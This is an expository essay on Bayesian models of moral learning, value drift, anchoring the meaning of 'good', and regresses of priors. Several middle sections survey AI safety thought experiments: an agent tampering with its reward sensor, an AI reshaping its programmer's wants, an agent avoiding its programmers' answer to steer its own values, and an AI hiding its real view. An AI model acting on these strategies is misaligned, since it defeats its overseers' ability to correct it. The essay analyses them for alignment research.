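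A simulated society that began with impartial values kept them even when most new attachments were within the group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that this may be a "moral ratchet", since caring about everyone already includes caring about one's own group. However, this simulation included only positive attachments. Their result about hatred suggests that a society could lose its impartial values if people also come to hate outsiders.

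### How much of this has evidence from people

These results all come from simulations with no human participants, so they show what would follow if people learned this way. The direction of change also depends partly on the set of available principles, which already includes "all people" before anyone gives it much weight.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies layered inference to people's choices on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The model gives each respondent weights on features such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on a red light, and draws these weights from a group norm. The researchers sampled groups of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents who had each made 13 choices, and used everyone's first eight choices to predict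 the other five.

The layered model's predictions improved as the group grew, but those of a version that treated each respondent separately did not. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, people also took longer over dilemmas for which the model's predictions were less certain. Kim and colleagues regard this as evidence that the model describes how people think, but any model that identified the difficult dilemmas would predict the same delay.

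This is good evidence that a statistician can recover people's moral weights from a few choices by pooling them. It isn't evidence that children do the same, and it doesn't test the meta-values, since nobody in the study was learning values from anyone else. Such a test should be possible with the slider developed in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025), which measures how much someone values another person's welfare relative to their own from a single response. Researchers could use it before and after someone makes a new friend to see whether the weight the person gives to strangers from the friend's group also changes.

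The nearest result on people changing their own valuations comes from *Social Information Is Integrated into Value and Confidence Judgments According to Its Reliability* (De Martino, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, 2017), in which people valued consumer goods after seeing online reviews. They revised their valuations roughly in line with Bayes' rule, allowing for how sure they had been and how reliable the reviews were. But a review is evidence about the product, so people can learn from it without adopting the reviewer's values.

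### Reward as evidence of one's own values

People also talk as if they could be mistaken about their own values, for example when they say they thought they wanted something and then found it disappointing. In the LessWrong post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell take this literally. They propose that people have beliefs about their values and update those beliefs in the ordinary way, with the brain's reward signals as evidence. If they are right, people could infer their own values with the same machinery they use to infer a neighbour's.

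On this account, a feeling of pleasure is an observation like any other, so another cause can explain it away. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that they value an activity. They expect to feel strong pleasure with 80% probability if they value it and 10% if they don't. Feeling that pleasure raises their estimate from 20% to 67%. But if they had just taken a drug that by itself produces such pleasure 90% of the time, their estimate would rise only to 21%.

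Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out an idealised version for artificial agents. The agent has a prior $C(u)$ over possible utility functions, and a reward $r$ in state $s$ rules out every function that gives $s$ a different value:

$$C(u\mid s,r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{\sum_{u'} C(u')\,[u'(s)=r]},$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if not. Their aim was to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. Wentworth and Lorell say that having beliefs about values allows people to avoid this, but Everitt and Hutter show that such beliefs are not enough. An agent that updates by this formula and has no other constraint values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

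To see why, suppose the agent considers two utility functions equally likely. One gives a state with a jammed sensor the value 1, and the other gives it 0. The agent can predict that a jammed sensor will read 1 and that it will then conclude the first function is correct, so jamming the sensor looks ideal. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions for which the expected reward signal matches the value the agent currently expects the resulting state to have. Here the agent expects a signal of 1 but a value of only 0.5, so the rule forbids the action. The drug-taker above avoids the mistake differently, by including the drug in their model as another cause of pleasure. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose the prior $C(u)$.

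A more basic objection is that updating beliefs about one's values does not show that there is any fact to learn. A Bayesian can correctly update beliefs about the position of a dog that does not exist. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and say that values are real only in the sense that a fictional character is. Readers can learn about Harry Potter and use what they learn to predict what will happen in the next book, although no such boy exists. Similarly, a person's values are "a thing" to the extent that one consistent set of valuations compactly describes their rewards. Wentworth and Lorell add that whether rewards have such a description is an empirical question, and that if they do not, the sceptic is right that there is nothing to learn.

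They use the same test to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about those values. If having children permanently alters what a person finds rewarding, one set of valuations best describes the earlier rewards and another best describes the later ones, so the values have changed. Someone who thought they wanted power, but finds they hate stepping on others to get it, may realise they would always have felt this way, in which case only their beliefs about their values have changed.

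The test is clear in principle but often leaves room for choice. One commenter gave the example of rats that dislike very salty food until they are short of salt and then seek it out. Their values may have changed, or they may always have valued a healthy balance. The reply was that the more compact description is the one to use. Another commenter noted that one drug user will say the drug is hacking their rewards, while another will say they simply love it. A third imagined a person who has lost all reward signals and can program new ones. That person would presumably use their values to choose the rewards, so the rewards could not be the source of the values. One author compared this to restoring a wiped database from a cached copy, where the database is still the normal source. This is a reasonable answer for an unusual case, but it implies that what people currently believe about their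 values can sometimes determine the evidence.

Even with complete success, people would only learn what they value. Wentworth argues in the 2025 post *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that people use "goodness" and "human values" to mean different things.

### Learning values and adopting them

Inferring what other people value is ordinary learning. The weights the girl's mother uses are unknowns in a joint distribution, her actions are evidence about them, and a bad estimate leads to bad predictions. An anthropologist who watched the same family could reach the same posterior without changing her own values.

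The girl's adoption of those values is a different kind of step. Her data and her beliefs about everyone are the same whether her attachment to her mother is 0.1, 1 or 10, but she ends up with a different moral theory in each case. Watching her neighbours for longer would improve her estimates of their weights, but she still would not learn how much those weights should count towards her own, or whether a conflict between her principles and her affections should change the principles.

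One could try to turn the girl's adoption of her mother's values into conditioning by adding "what is good" to the joint distribution and treating those values as evidence about it. The girl would then need a likelihood for her mother holding these values if a given thing were good. A shopper can check how reliable reviewers are by trying the products, and the girl could similarly compare her mother's values with her own feelings, but she would need another likelihood to connect those feelings to goodness. She can observe how well the values and feelings agree, but she has to supply the rule for inferring what is good from either.

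## How the meaning of "good" and "bad" can drift

If the girl who took on her mother's values later changes her rule for inferring what is good, she will call different acts good without having learned anything new about them, though the change may feel the same to her as learning.

### Three kinds of change

When people start calling different acts good, one of three things may have happened:

- They have a new belief about which acts are good, by the same standard as before. Someone who thinks it wrong to cause needless pain, and then becomes convinced that fish feel pain, will conclude that some kinds of fishing are wrong.
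- They have a new standard of goodness, chosen by a higher standard that has stayed the same. A hospital committed to fairness might stop giving kidneys to whoever has waited longest and give them to whoever would gain the most years of life, because its staff have decided that this is fairer.
- The word has come to pick out something else. If people began to use "good" for whatever is popular, many sentences containing the word would go from false to true, but no act would have become any better. This is drift of meaning.

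A layered model can represent new beliefs and new standards as shifts of probability on different layers, and Bayes' rule determines the size of each shift. If the meaning of "good" drifts, the variable with that label comes to stand for something else, but the arithmetic stays the same.

The signers of the American Declaration of Independence held that all men are created equal, but they did not intend to give women the vote. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong still sees a fairly straight line from their words to the suffragettes, as he explains in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast.

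All three descriptions could fit that line. If a signer thought that everyone capable of self-government has equal rights, but believed that women were not capable of it, evidence about women's abilities would have given him a new belief. If he thought that only men had rights, but also that laws should not draw arbitrary distinctions, an argument that sex is an arbitrary distinction would have given him a new standard. Or perhaps no fact or argument he would have accepted leads to votes for women, and later generations used his phrase for a different idea. In that case the meaning drifted, and it would be a mistake to accuse him of misapplying his own principle, because his principle was not the one later generations had in mind.

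The change in the law looks the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, we would have to know what the signers would have accepted, but nobody can ask them now, and they may not have agreed with each other.

Records of living people's judgements have a similar limitation. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to have simplified their method, weighing fewer facts about the patients. Other participants' changes looked random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted.

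The researchers ask whether an AI meant to follow someone's moral preferences should use the earlier answer, the later one, an average or none of these. They think it depends on whether the person has adopted new values, which a list of choices does not show. Two weeks is also too short to learn much about moral change that takes generations.

### A speaker and an anchor

A toy model with invented numbers shows what keeps the meaning of "good" from drifting. A learner wants to know which acts are good and listens to a speaker who calls acts good or bad. The learner assigns probability 0.8 to the speaker being reliable (right 90% of the time) and 0.2 to the speaker being unreliable (right 10% of the time). Before hearing any verdicts, the learner thinks each act is equally likely to be good or bad.

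If the speaker calls the same act good $n$ times, with independent errors, the probability that it is good becomes

$$\frac{0.8\times0.9^n + 0.2\times0.1^n}{0.9^n+0.1^n}.$$

One "good" verdict raises the probability that the act is good from 0.5 to 0.74, and a second raises it to 0.79. Further "good" verdicts never raise it above 0.8. After a long run of them, two explanations remain: the act is good and the speaker is reliable, or the act is bad and the speaker is unreliable. Both predict the verdicts equally well, so their odds stay at the original 4 to 1. The probability that the speaker is reliable also stays at 0.8.

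Now suppose the learner is certain that a particular act, such as rescuing a drowning child, is good. This judgement is an anchor, which the learner holds fixed and uses to check other uses of the word. The speaker calls the act bad three times. A reliable speaker has a probability of 0.001 of doing this, and an unreliable one has a probability of 0.729. The odds that the speaker is reliable therefore fall from 4 to 1 in favour to about 182 to 1 against. From then on, the learner will treat the speaker's praise of any other act as evidence that the act is bad.

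If the learner gives the anchor a probability of only 0.95, the same three verdicts also count against the anchor, which falls to 0.83.

| | Before any verdict on the anchor | After three "bad" verdicts, anchor certain | After three "bad" verdicts, anchor at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker is reliable | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Anchor act is good | 1 or 0.95 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Another act is good, after one "good" verdict | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

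More verdicts from this speaker would barely lower the anchor further. But if a second independent speaker of the same kind also calls the rescue bad three times, the anchor falls to 0.55. A third such speaker brings it down to 0.23, so the learner, who has followed Bayes' rule throughout, now thinks rescuing a drowning child is probably bad.

Whether this is a discovery or a drift of meaning depends on what originally fixed the meaning of "good". If it meant "whatever speakers like these usually approve of", the learner has corrected a mistake, but if it meant "acts like rescuing a drowning child", the learner no longer uses the word with its original meaning. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a fixed assumption, rather than the calculation, keeps the meaning in place. Correct updating can gradually weaken an assumption held with slightly less than certainty.

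Certainty can also mislead the learner. If the anchor act is bad and the speaker is reliable, a learner who is certain the act is good will interpret every correct verdict as its opposite, and further verdicts on the anchor can't correct the error.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each outcome to that person, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The behaviour is $p(R)$. Define the reversed planner $-p$ as one that treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its opposite. Then

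$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

Someone who pursues their goals well behaves exactly like someone with the opposite goals who pursues them equally badly. Even an observer who could predict everything a person would ever do could not tell which of the two they were.

The reversed explanation can't be ruled out as too complicated, because reversing both parts takes only a few extra symbols. The simplest explanations, such as one on which people want to do whatever they do, are also useless. This part of the result is less formal than the rest, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply. They add that people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

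In the constructed model, the anchor and the 0.8 are both assumptions of this kind. If the learner had no anchor and thought the speaker equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, the probability it assigns to each act would stay at 0.5, however many verdicts it received.

### Revising the rules for revision

A learner could also have rules for revising its anchors, and further rules for revising those. In an online discussion in 2010, Vladimir Nesov argued that this makes no real difference. He distinguished a person's likes, which change all the time with observation and reflection, from their "formal preference", which resembles a prior in that it includes both the person's current views and the procedure for changing them. Adding a further procedure to revise that one only renames the parts of a fixed whole, much as averaging out the top layer turns a stack of probabilities into one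 prior. Nesov used "value drift" for a change in formal preference itself, which does not come from the procedure and is always undesirable by the person's existing preference.

Another participant replied that their preferences had changed many times. They predicted that however preference was formally defined, some people would alter theirs. Nesov agreed that people's preferences drift, but asked whether people find this desirable. Anyone who wants different preferences must want them according to some criterion they already hold, and a full account of their preference would include that criterion.

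Nesov's claim is true by definition for any reasoner that has a complete procedure, but it does not show that people have one. He admitted that he could not define formal preference and that formalising it might prove impossible. People also endorse changes without a criterion for judging the result. Someone about to become a parent may expect to care about different things in ten years, and welcome this without knowing what those things will be. Nesov could count "let parenthood change me" as part of the procedure, but a procedure that loose would allow almost any outcome, so little would count as drift. The future parent does lose something, because their later self will do less for the things they care about now, but they may reasonably think the change is worth it.

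Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) contains a more detailed version of the idea that something must stay fixed. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, imagines an AI built to do what its programmer wants. It earns points for each unit it provides of something the programmer wants, with more points per unit for stronger wants. If what the programmer wants is hard to get, the AI will score higher by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms. People would not call that a good future, so they cannot mean "whatever I end up wanting" by "right".

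Yudkowsky compares two calculators. An ordinary one computes 2 + 3 and can get it wrong. The other computes what it will display when someone presses those keys, so any answer it displays is correct. He thinks people resemble the ordinary calculator, and that "right" names a fixed question about how to protect people, how everyone can have more fun and many other things, including how moral arguments may change the question.

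The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments whether someone whose moral views change meant something different before the change or was mistaken either before or after it. He imagined Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure but would care about everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that when Mary asks what she should do, her question already includes her responsiveness to those arguments, so the ordinary word "should" refers to the conclusions they would lead her to. A drug that had the same effect would not count as an argument. Mary would therefore be adopting new standards on the basis of a fixed higher one, while an unwanted drug would cause drift.

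Ord then described a chain of three standards. Changing to the second is good by the first standard, and changing to the third is good by the second, but changing to the third is not good by the first. Two good changes may therefore add up to a bad one. Yudkowsky called such a result progress, and said that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. His reply is reasonable, but it shows that "fixed" is ambiguous. It could mean that each step must be good by the standard held just before it, or that the final result must be good by the original standard. The first requirement allows a long series of good steps to end in a result that is bad by the original standard, as the anchor did with three speakers.

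Another commenter doubted that even learning facts is a safe step, because a clever AI could choose which facts to mention and in what order. Yudkowsky accepted that different orders might lead the same person to different values. He suggested examining many orders and seeing where the results agree. This would help when the result depends on the order in which someone happens to learn the facts, but someone still has to decide what counts as an argument.

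### Learners that steer what they learn

The learner in the speaker model only listened, but a learner that also acts on its values may have a reason to influence what it learns about them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows this with an example called Cake or Death.

An agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one unit if it is the right thing to produce. If the agent acts at once, it will cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 1.5. It can also ask its programmers first, and will fully accept their answer. If it doesn't know what they will say, it expects to end up with either one cake, worth 1, or three deaths, worth 3, with equal probability. The agent therefore asks, because asking has an expected value of 2.

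Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would lead to a single cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question and kills three people. If its options were instead to make three cakes or kill one person, it would give up some utility to get the answer "cake". People sometimes do something similar, as when someone who enjoys meat avoids a documentary about farming because they expect it to change their mind.

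The agent's mistake is that it can predict how its values will change but has not changed them yet. The reflection principle rules this out for an ordinary Bayesian's beliefs about facts. Armstrong proposes a matching condition for values. If $C(u)$ means that the utility function $u$ is the correct one, then for every action $a$,

$$\mathbf{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. An agent that satisfies it and foresees the answer "cake" will already value cake.

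The condition does not rule out every kind of manipulation. Suppose the agent can make either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and will find out which before it acts. If it asks the programmers, they will say that the harder option is the right one. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent again avoids asking. The condition still holds, because cake and death remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong proposes requiring the condition to hold given any further fact, such as "cake is easy". He does not know how to build an agent that satisfies this requirement and thinks it may be too strong.

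*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) develops the idea with the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 to a child who has settled on it, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who has chosen that instead. What the child is doing by asking depends on its beliefs about its parents.

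If the child knows that its parents agree but not which career they favour, either parent's answer reveals a fact that was already settled. The researchers call this uninfluenceable learning, and it works like ordinary conditioning. But if the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its own values by choosing whom to ask. This makes the learning riggable, and the child will even accept a loss to get the answer it wants. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by one unit, whichever career it adopts. The child will still ask her, because it ends up with 9, while asking the father would give it 1. It does so even though the lost unit makes it worse off by the standards of both careers.

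A third case satisfies conservation of expected ethics but still allows manipulation. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will want its own side to lose. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the reversal doesn't change its goals on average. But the agent still reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

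These results show when learning about values means discovering something. In the speaker model, "good" is a fact and the speakers' verdicts are evidence about it, so the learner cannot make an act good by choosing its speakers carefully. It could do so if "good" meant whatever the last speaker said.

Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from one utility function to another, it receives a compensating reward. If it expected 10 units from keeping its old values and expects 4 from the new ones, the reward is 6, and the total is 10 either way. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the switch or by bringing it about. The drawback is that it doesn't care about its future values until it has them, so it would sacrifice anything it will later value for a tiny gain now.

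### When the old categories break down

Even if a learner never manipulates its evidence, the categories behind a word may stop working in a new situation. Armstrong calls this model splintering, and he uses the term concept extrapolation for extending the old word to the new situation. In the AXRP interview, he gives examples from science. The concept of energy survived relativity in a slightly different form that is clearly a continuation of the old one. Temperature has two successors, the quantity physicists define and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements have no real successor.

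Armstrong's group built a test of this with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". Because the face and the word always agree, an AI trained on these pictures has no reason to distinguish them. The test then shows it smiling faces marked "sad". Armstrong wants the AI to detect that the two features no longer match and to produce several candidates for what the original labels meant. New pictures without labels can show which features can vary separately, but not which one the labels were for.

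"Good" could splinter in the same way. Armstrong argues that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is currently a clear line between humans and other animals. Some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, the concept of human rights would be much harder to apply.

Such cases do not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of change. Someone who decides that Neanderthals have human rights may already know every fact about them and have no higher standard that settles the question. But they have not clearly changed what the phrase applies to either, because earlier speakers never had to decide whether it covered Neanderthals. The change counts as drift only if the new use also conflicts with cases that were already settled.

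When several extensions seem acceptable, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture of them, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. An outcome that scores 50 on each of two extensions then beats one that scores 99 on the first and 1 on the second. This fails if the extensions are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines someone who wants a high bank balance. This preference could be extended to always wanting it high, or to wanting it high only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Armstrong would ignore the second extension unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to it. This is sensible, but his own work with Mindermann implies that behaviour alone can never exclude a reversal. He accepts that people have to judge which changes in the world are relevant.

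He also wants the extended values to look, in retrospect, like those of a Bayesian who had been gathering information all along. This requirement is weak on its own, because almost any single change of probabilities counts as superconditioning.

### Anchors outside the learner

If the learner's judgements can erode, one might anchor "good" to something the learner cannot affect. A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* proposed defining human values for an AI by events that happened before anyone switched it on. The AI could not then succeed by altering people, because it cannot alter the past. This blocks the iron-atom strategy, but the choice of date matters a lot. Another commenter asked whether someone born in 1800 should have refused to listen to arguments against slavery.

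According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), current methods often treat one set of values, or a user's preferences as inferred so far, as a fixed target. This unintentionally ties the AI to the values of a particular time.

Another proposal would let values change but accept only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that doing nothing always passes this test and, in realistic cases, may often be the only action that does. The paper concludes that once preferences can change, one has to assume something about which of them count. Ammann likewise argues in *Premise one* that realistic models must treat human values as malleable, and adds the premise that some changes in those values are legitimate and others are not.

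In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Roger Dearnaley proposes to define "human values" as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, including their shared moral intuitions. Evolutionary psychology explains behaviour by the conditions in which a species evolved. The proposal has advantages as an anchor because what humans evolved to want is a fact that nobody can now change, and scientists can investigate it without first settling the nature of morality.

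Dearnaley also acknowledges that evolved intuitions have limits. They rank only some outcomes. Killing everyone is clearly bad by these intuitions, but they leave many other questions open, so a wide range of complete value systems would fit them. They can also be out of date, like the taste for sugar that now leads to diabetes. For such cases, Dearnaley falls back on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This is Yudkowsky's older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, and one commenter argued that the new anchor continues that proposal rather than replacing it. Dearnaley largely agreed, but said that reflecting on our values is itself something humans evolved to do.

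A second commenter objected that evolved values favour one's own tribe, and that concern for all people is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replied that in a connected world with nuclear weapons, people should count the whole species as their tribe. This is good advice, but it is based on what would serve people now and not on what they evolved to value, so evolved values alone do not settle the question.

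The sharpest dispute is over whether AIs could matter morally. Dearnaley argues that moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, so extending it to an AI built to serve people is a category error. A reader replied that the suffering of any sentient being matters, regardless of evolution. Under Dearnaley's definition the reader is misapplying a concept, but as the reader uses the word "good", that definition describes something else. Evolutionary psychology could explain why people have both intuitions, but it cannot show which one should determine the meaning of "good".

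Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine another argument, that the evolutionary origin of our values counts against them. It applies the reasoning behind Hanson's case of the singing fleas to values. If natural selection shaped our values by how well they helped our ancestors reproduce, and not by whether they were correct, our confidence in them may be unjustified.

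Dale and Saad stress that such arguments are extremely controversial. Some versions challenge all moral values, while more modest ones challenge only particular attitudes, such as the wish for retribution or the preference for one's own species. Dearnaley's proposal avoids the challenge in one respect, because it only defines what humans value and makes no claim about moral truth. For the same reason, it does not fix the meaning of "good", since one can still ask whether human values are good.

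These arguments might also erode an anchor. Dale and Saad suggest that an AI might behave well throughout its training, then change its values after encountering a debunking argument. Training it on such arguments in advance is also risky, because an AI that learns to discount tribal bias might go on to discount the importance of friends and family, which has similar origins. They have not tested either possibility.

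### Certainty about values and open questions

Making an AI certain of its anchor would prevent this erosion, but Wei Dai, who devised the example of the optimist made by a coin toss, sees a different problem with certainty. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent philosopher, human or artificial, should be uncertain. Some think there are objective moral truths, while others think a person's real values are the ones they would reach after long reflection.

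On several of these views, however, it might be wrong for an AI to always serve human values. If there are objective moral truths, they could conflict with what humans want. If an agent's real values are those it would reach on reflection, an AI's real values might differ from ours. An AI that takes these possibilities seriously cannot be completely sure that it should do what humans want.

Wei Dai worries that training an AI to be certain will distort its reasoning. The AI might adopt whichever philosophical theory best protects its certainty, such as a strong denial that objective moral truths exist. Or it might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. It might also see the conflict and hide its real view.

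In the speaker model, this is the choice between an anchor at 1 and an anchor at 0.95. With an anchor at 1, the learner has to explain every contrary verdict by distrusting the speaker, and Wei Dai fears an AI would dismiss a good philosophical argument in the same way. With an anchor at 0.95, the learner can take the argument seriously, but enough plausible speakers can persuade it to abandon almost any view.

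One reader replied that a single AI need not do all of this. Some systems could study philosophy without having aims of their own, while others follow instructions and don't study philosophy. This would reduce the conflict inside any one system, and it is a good reason not to assume that every capable AI is a single agent with one set of beliefs and goals. But the people giving the instructions would still have to decide which philosophical conclusions to act on, and they would need their own anchors for that.

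## Where the layers stop and whether any must stay fixed

Someone who chooses an anchor must decide how firmly to hold it, and can then ask how sure to be of that decision. The same question applies to layered models, because a hyperprior is itself a prior. Hanson's pre-prior would also need a source. If every prior needs a distribution over it, the layers never end, and a reasoner who stops somewhere has assumed the top layer.

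Some statisticians have replied that the top layer hardly matters once it is far enough from the data. An AI researcher has tried instead to design a learner in which no layer is fixed.

### Savage's endless hierarchy

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, reached the regress while looking for a way to repair inconsistent opinions. He imagines someone who considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads in total is more likely than heads on both of the first two tosses. If the results are equally probable, the first event has probability 6/32 and the second 8/32, so the person must give up one of the opinions. Savage would keep the equal probabilities, because he feels surer of them. But his theory has no way to express being surer of one probability than of another, and he admits that second-order probabilities are a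 tempting way to express it.

He rejected them for two reasons. Max Woodbury had already put to him the collapse argument that Kyburg later made, in which the second-order probabilities average out to a single "composite" probability. Savage also saw no reason to stop at the second order. If $E_n$ is the average over layer $n$, the composite probability of an event $B$ in an endless hierarchy would be the limit of

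$$E_n(E_{n-1}(\cdots E_2(P_1(B))\cdots)).$$

Savage thought that any interpretable theory with infinitely many layers would need this limit, so the layers would still end in a single number. He also thought they would make the theory less realistic. A note in the 1972 edition mentions an alternative, which is to replace the single distribution with a set of distributions.

### Good's ladder and his rule for stopping

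Good answered these objections in a paper given at a conference in Valencia and printed in *Bayesian Statistics* (Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues, 1980). In the most common version of his hierarchy, a type I probability is physical, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. A type II probability is a more or less logical distribution over that chance, and a type III probability is a person's own distribution over the hyperparameters of the type II distribution.

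Good did not regard Woodbury's point as an objection. He saw the hierarchy as a technique for sharpening one's probabilities, so arriving at one number meant that the technique had worked. If a person can give only a range at the highest level, the composite probability will also be a range.

He also wasn't worried by endless layers of priors. He thought that probabilities of a higher type are "woollier", but that this matters less, provided the calculations don't become too complicated. Otherwise, he argued, scientists would not agree with each other as often as they do. When Morris DeGroot said in the discussion that he wasn't sure what a woolly probability was, Good suggested measuring woolliness by the ratio of the highest odds a person would accept to the lowest. A probability between 0.5 and 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5, and one between 0.1 and 0.9 has a ratio of 81.

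The philosopher Isaac Levi joked that Good would go on adding layers until he got tired. Good replied that he stopped when he guessed that the expected utility of going further, allowing for the effort, was negative. He had to guess because calculating it would require more probabilities, which would raise the same question. His rule is sensible advice about when to stop, but it does not show that the layer he stops at is correct.

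DeGroot and Lindley both told Good that subjective probability was the only kind anyone needed. He agreed that it was the most fundamental, and said that people who recognize one kind of probability could coexist with those who recognize three.

### An endless series of coins

In David Hume's version of the regress, any judgement may be mistaken, so a person should lower their confidence to allow for that, then lower it again because the allowance may be mistaken, and so on until no confidence remains. Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (2011) that infinitely many layers can still leave the original claim with a definite probability. In *Biased Coins* (2014), they supported this with a model based on machines that make coins.

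A simple model of this kind, with invented numbers, shows how it can happen. Each machine can make a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads or a coin with a 0.3 chance. To decide which to make, the operator tosses a coin from the machine above, and makes the 0.8 coin if it lands heads. That machine's operator did the same with a coin from the next machine up, and so on. Let $P_n$ be the probability that the coin from the machine $n$ levels up lands heads. For the bottom coin,

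$$P_0 = 0.8\,P_1 + 0.3\,(1-P_1) = 0.3 + 0.5\,P_1,$$

and applying the same step $n$ times gives

$$P_0 = 0.6\,(1-0.5^n) + 0.5^n P_n.$$

Someone who knows nothing about the coin one level up can say only that $P_0$ is between 0.3 and 0.8. If their ignorance starts three levels up, the range is 0.525 to 0.65. If it starts ten levels up, $P_0$ is within 0.001 of 0.6, whatever the probabilities are at that level and above.

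Hume's conclusion would follow if the worse coin never landed heads. The formula would then be $P_0 = 0.8^n P_n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. But a claim can be true even if the judgement supporting it is mistaken, just as the 0.3 coin can land heads. In *Till at last there remain nothing* (2017), Peijnenburg and Atkinson find Hume's argument invalid as it stands.

They also count Savage among those who thought an endless hierarchy would leave the original probability undetermined. That doesn't quite fit the passage above, in which Savage expects the limit to exist and objects that it would be one more sharp number. The coins are an answer to Hume's objection but not to Savage's.

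The fading also depends on what fraction of the influence from above each level passes on. The 0.5 in the formula is that fraction, and it equals the difference between the two coins' chances of heads. Suppose the difference is 3/4 for the bottom machine, 8/9 for the next, 15/16 for the next and so on, following 1 − 1/n² for n = 2, 3, 4 and up. The product of these fractions never falls below one half, so the top coin keeps at least half its influence however many machines there are.

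The answer of 0.6 depends entirely on the chances of 0.8 and 0.3, which are also assumptions. Peijnenburg and Atkinson think their result is in tension with *foundationalism*, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. A reply, *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification*, calls it plausible that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify an unconditional one, but says this is consistent with foundationalism. The coin example supports the reply, because the reasoner still has to get the conditional probabilities from somewhere, even though the top of the series no longer matters.

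### A chain of normal layers

The next example uses distributions over numbers. Take $k$ layers, each normal with variance 1 and centred on the layer above, with the top layer centred on zero:

$$\theta_k \sim N(0,1), \qquad \theta_j \mid \theta_{j+1} \sim N(\theta_{j+1},1), \qquad x \mid \theta_1 \sim N(\theta_1,1).$$

The reasoner sees one measurement, $x$, which is the sum of $k+1$ independent steps, one for each layer and one for measurement error. All the steps have the same distribution, so the reasoner should expect each to have contributed an equal share of $x$.

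The top quantity, $\theta_k$, is a single step, so its estimate moves from zero to

$$\frac{x}{k+1}.$$

The bottom quantity, $\theta_1$, is the sum of $k$ steps. Its prior variance is therefore $k$, and its estimate moves to $kx/(k+1)$. For a measurement of 6, the results are:

| Layers | Estimate of the top | Prior variance of the bottom | Estimate of the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
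| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 11 | 5.5 |

The reasoner learns about the top more slowly with each added layer. Better measurements of the same quantity would help little, because even someone who knew $\theta_1$ exactly would estimate the top at only $\theta_1/k$. As with the marbles, learning about a population requires more bags, and learning about the layer above that requires more populations.

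A mistake at the top also does less damage to the estimate at the bottom. If the reasoner had centred the top layer on $m$ instead of zero, the estimate of $\theta_1$ would be

$$\frac{kx+m}{k+1}.$$

With one layer, the choice of $m$ has half the weight. A second layer reduces this to 1/3, but a twelfth layer only reduces it from 1/12 to 1/13. Diminishing returns like these make Good's stopping rule reasonable.

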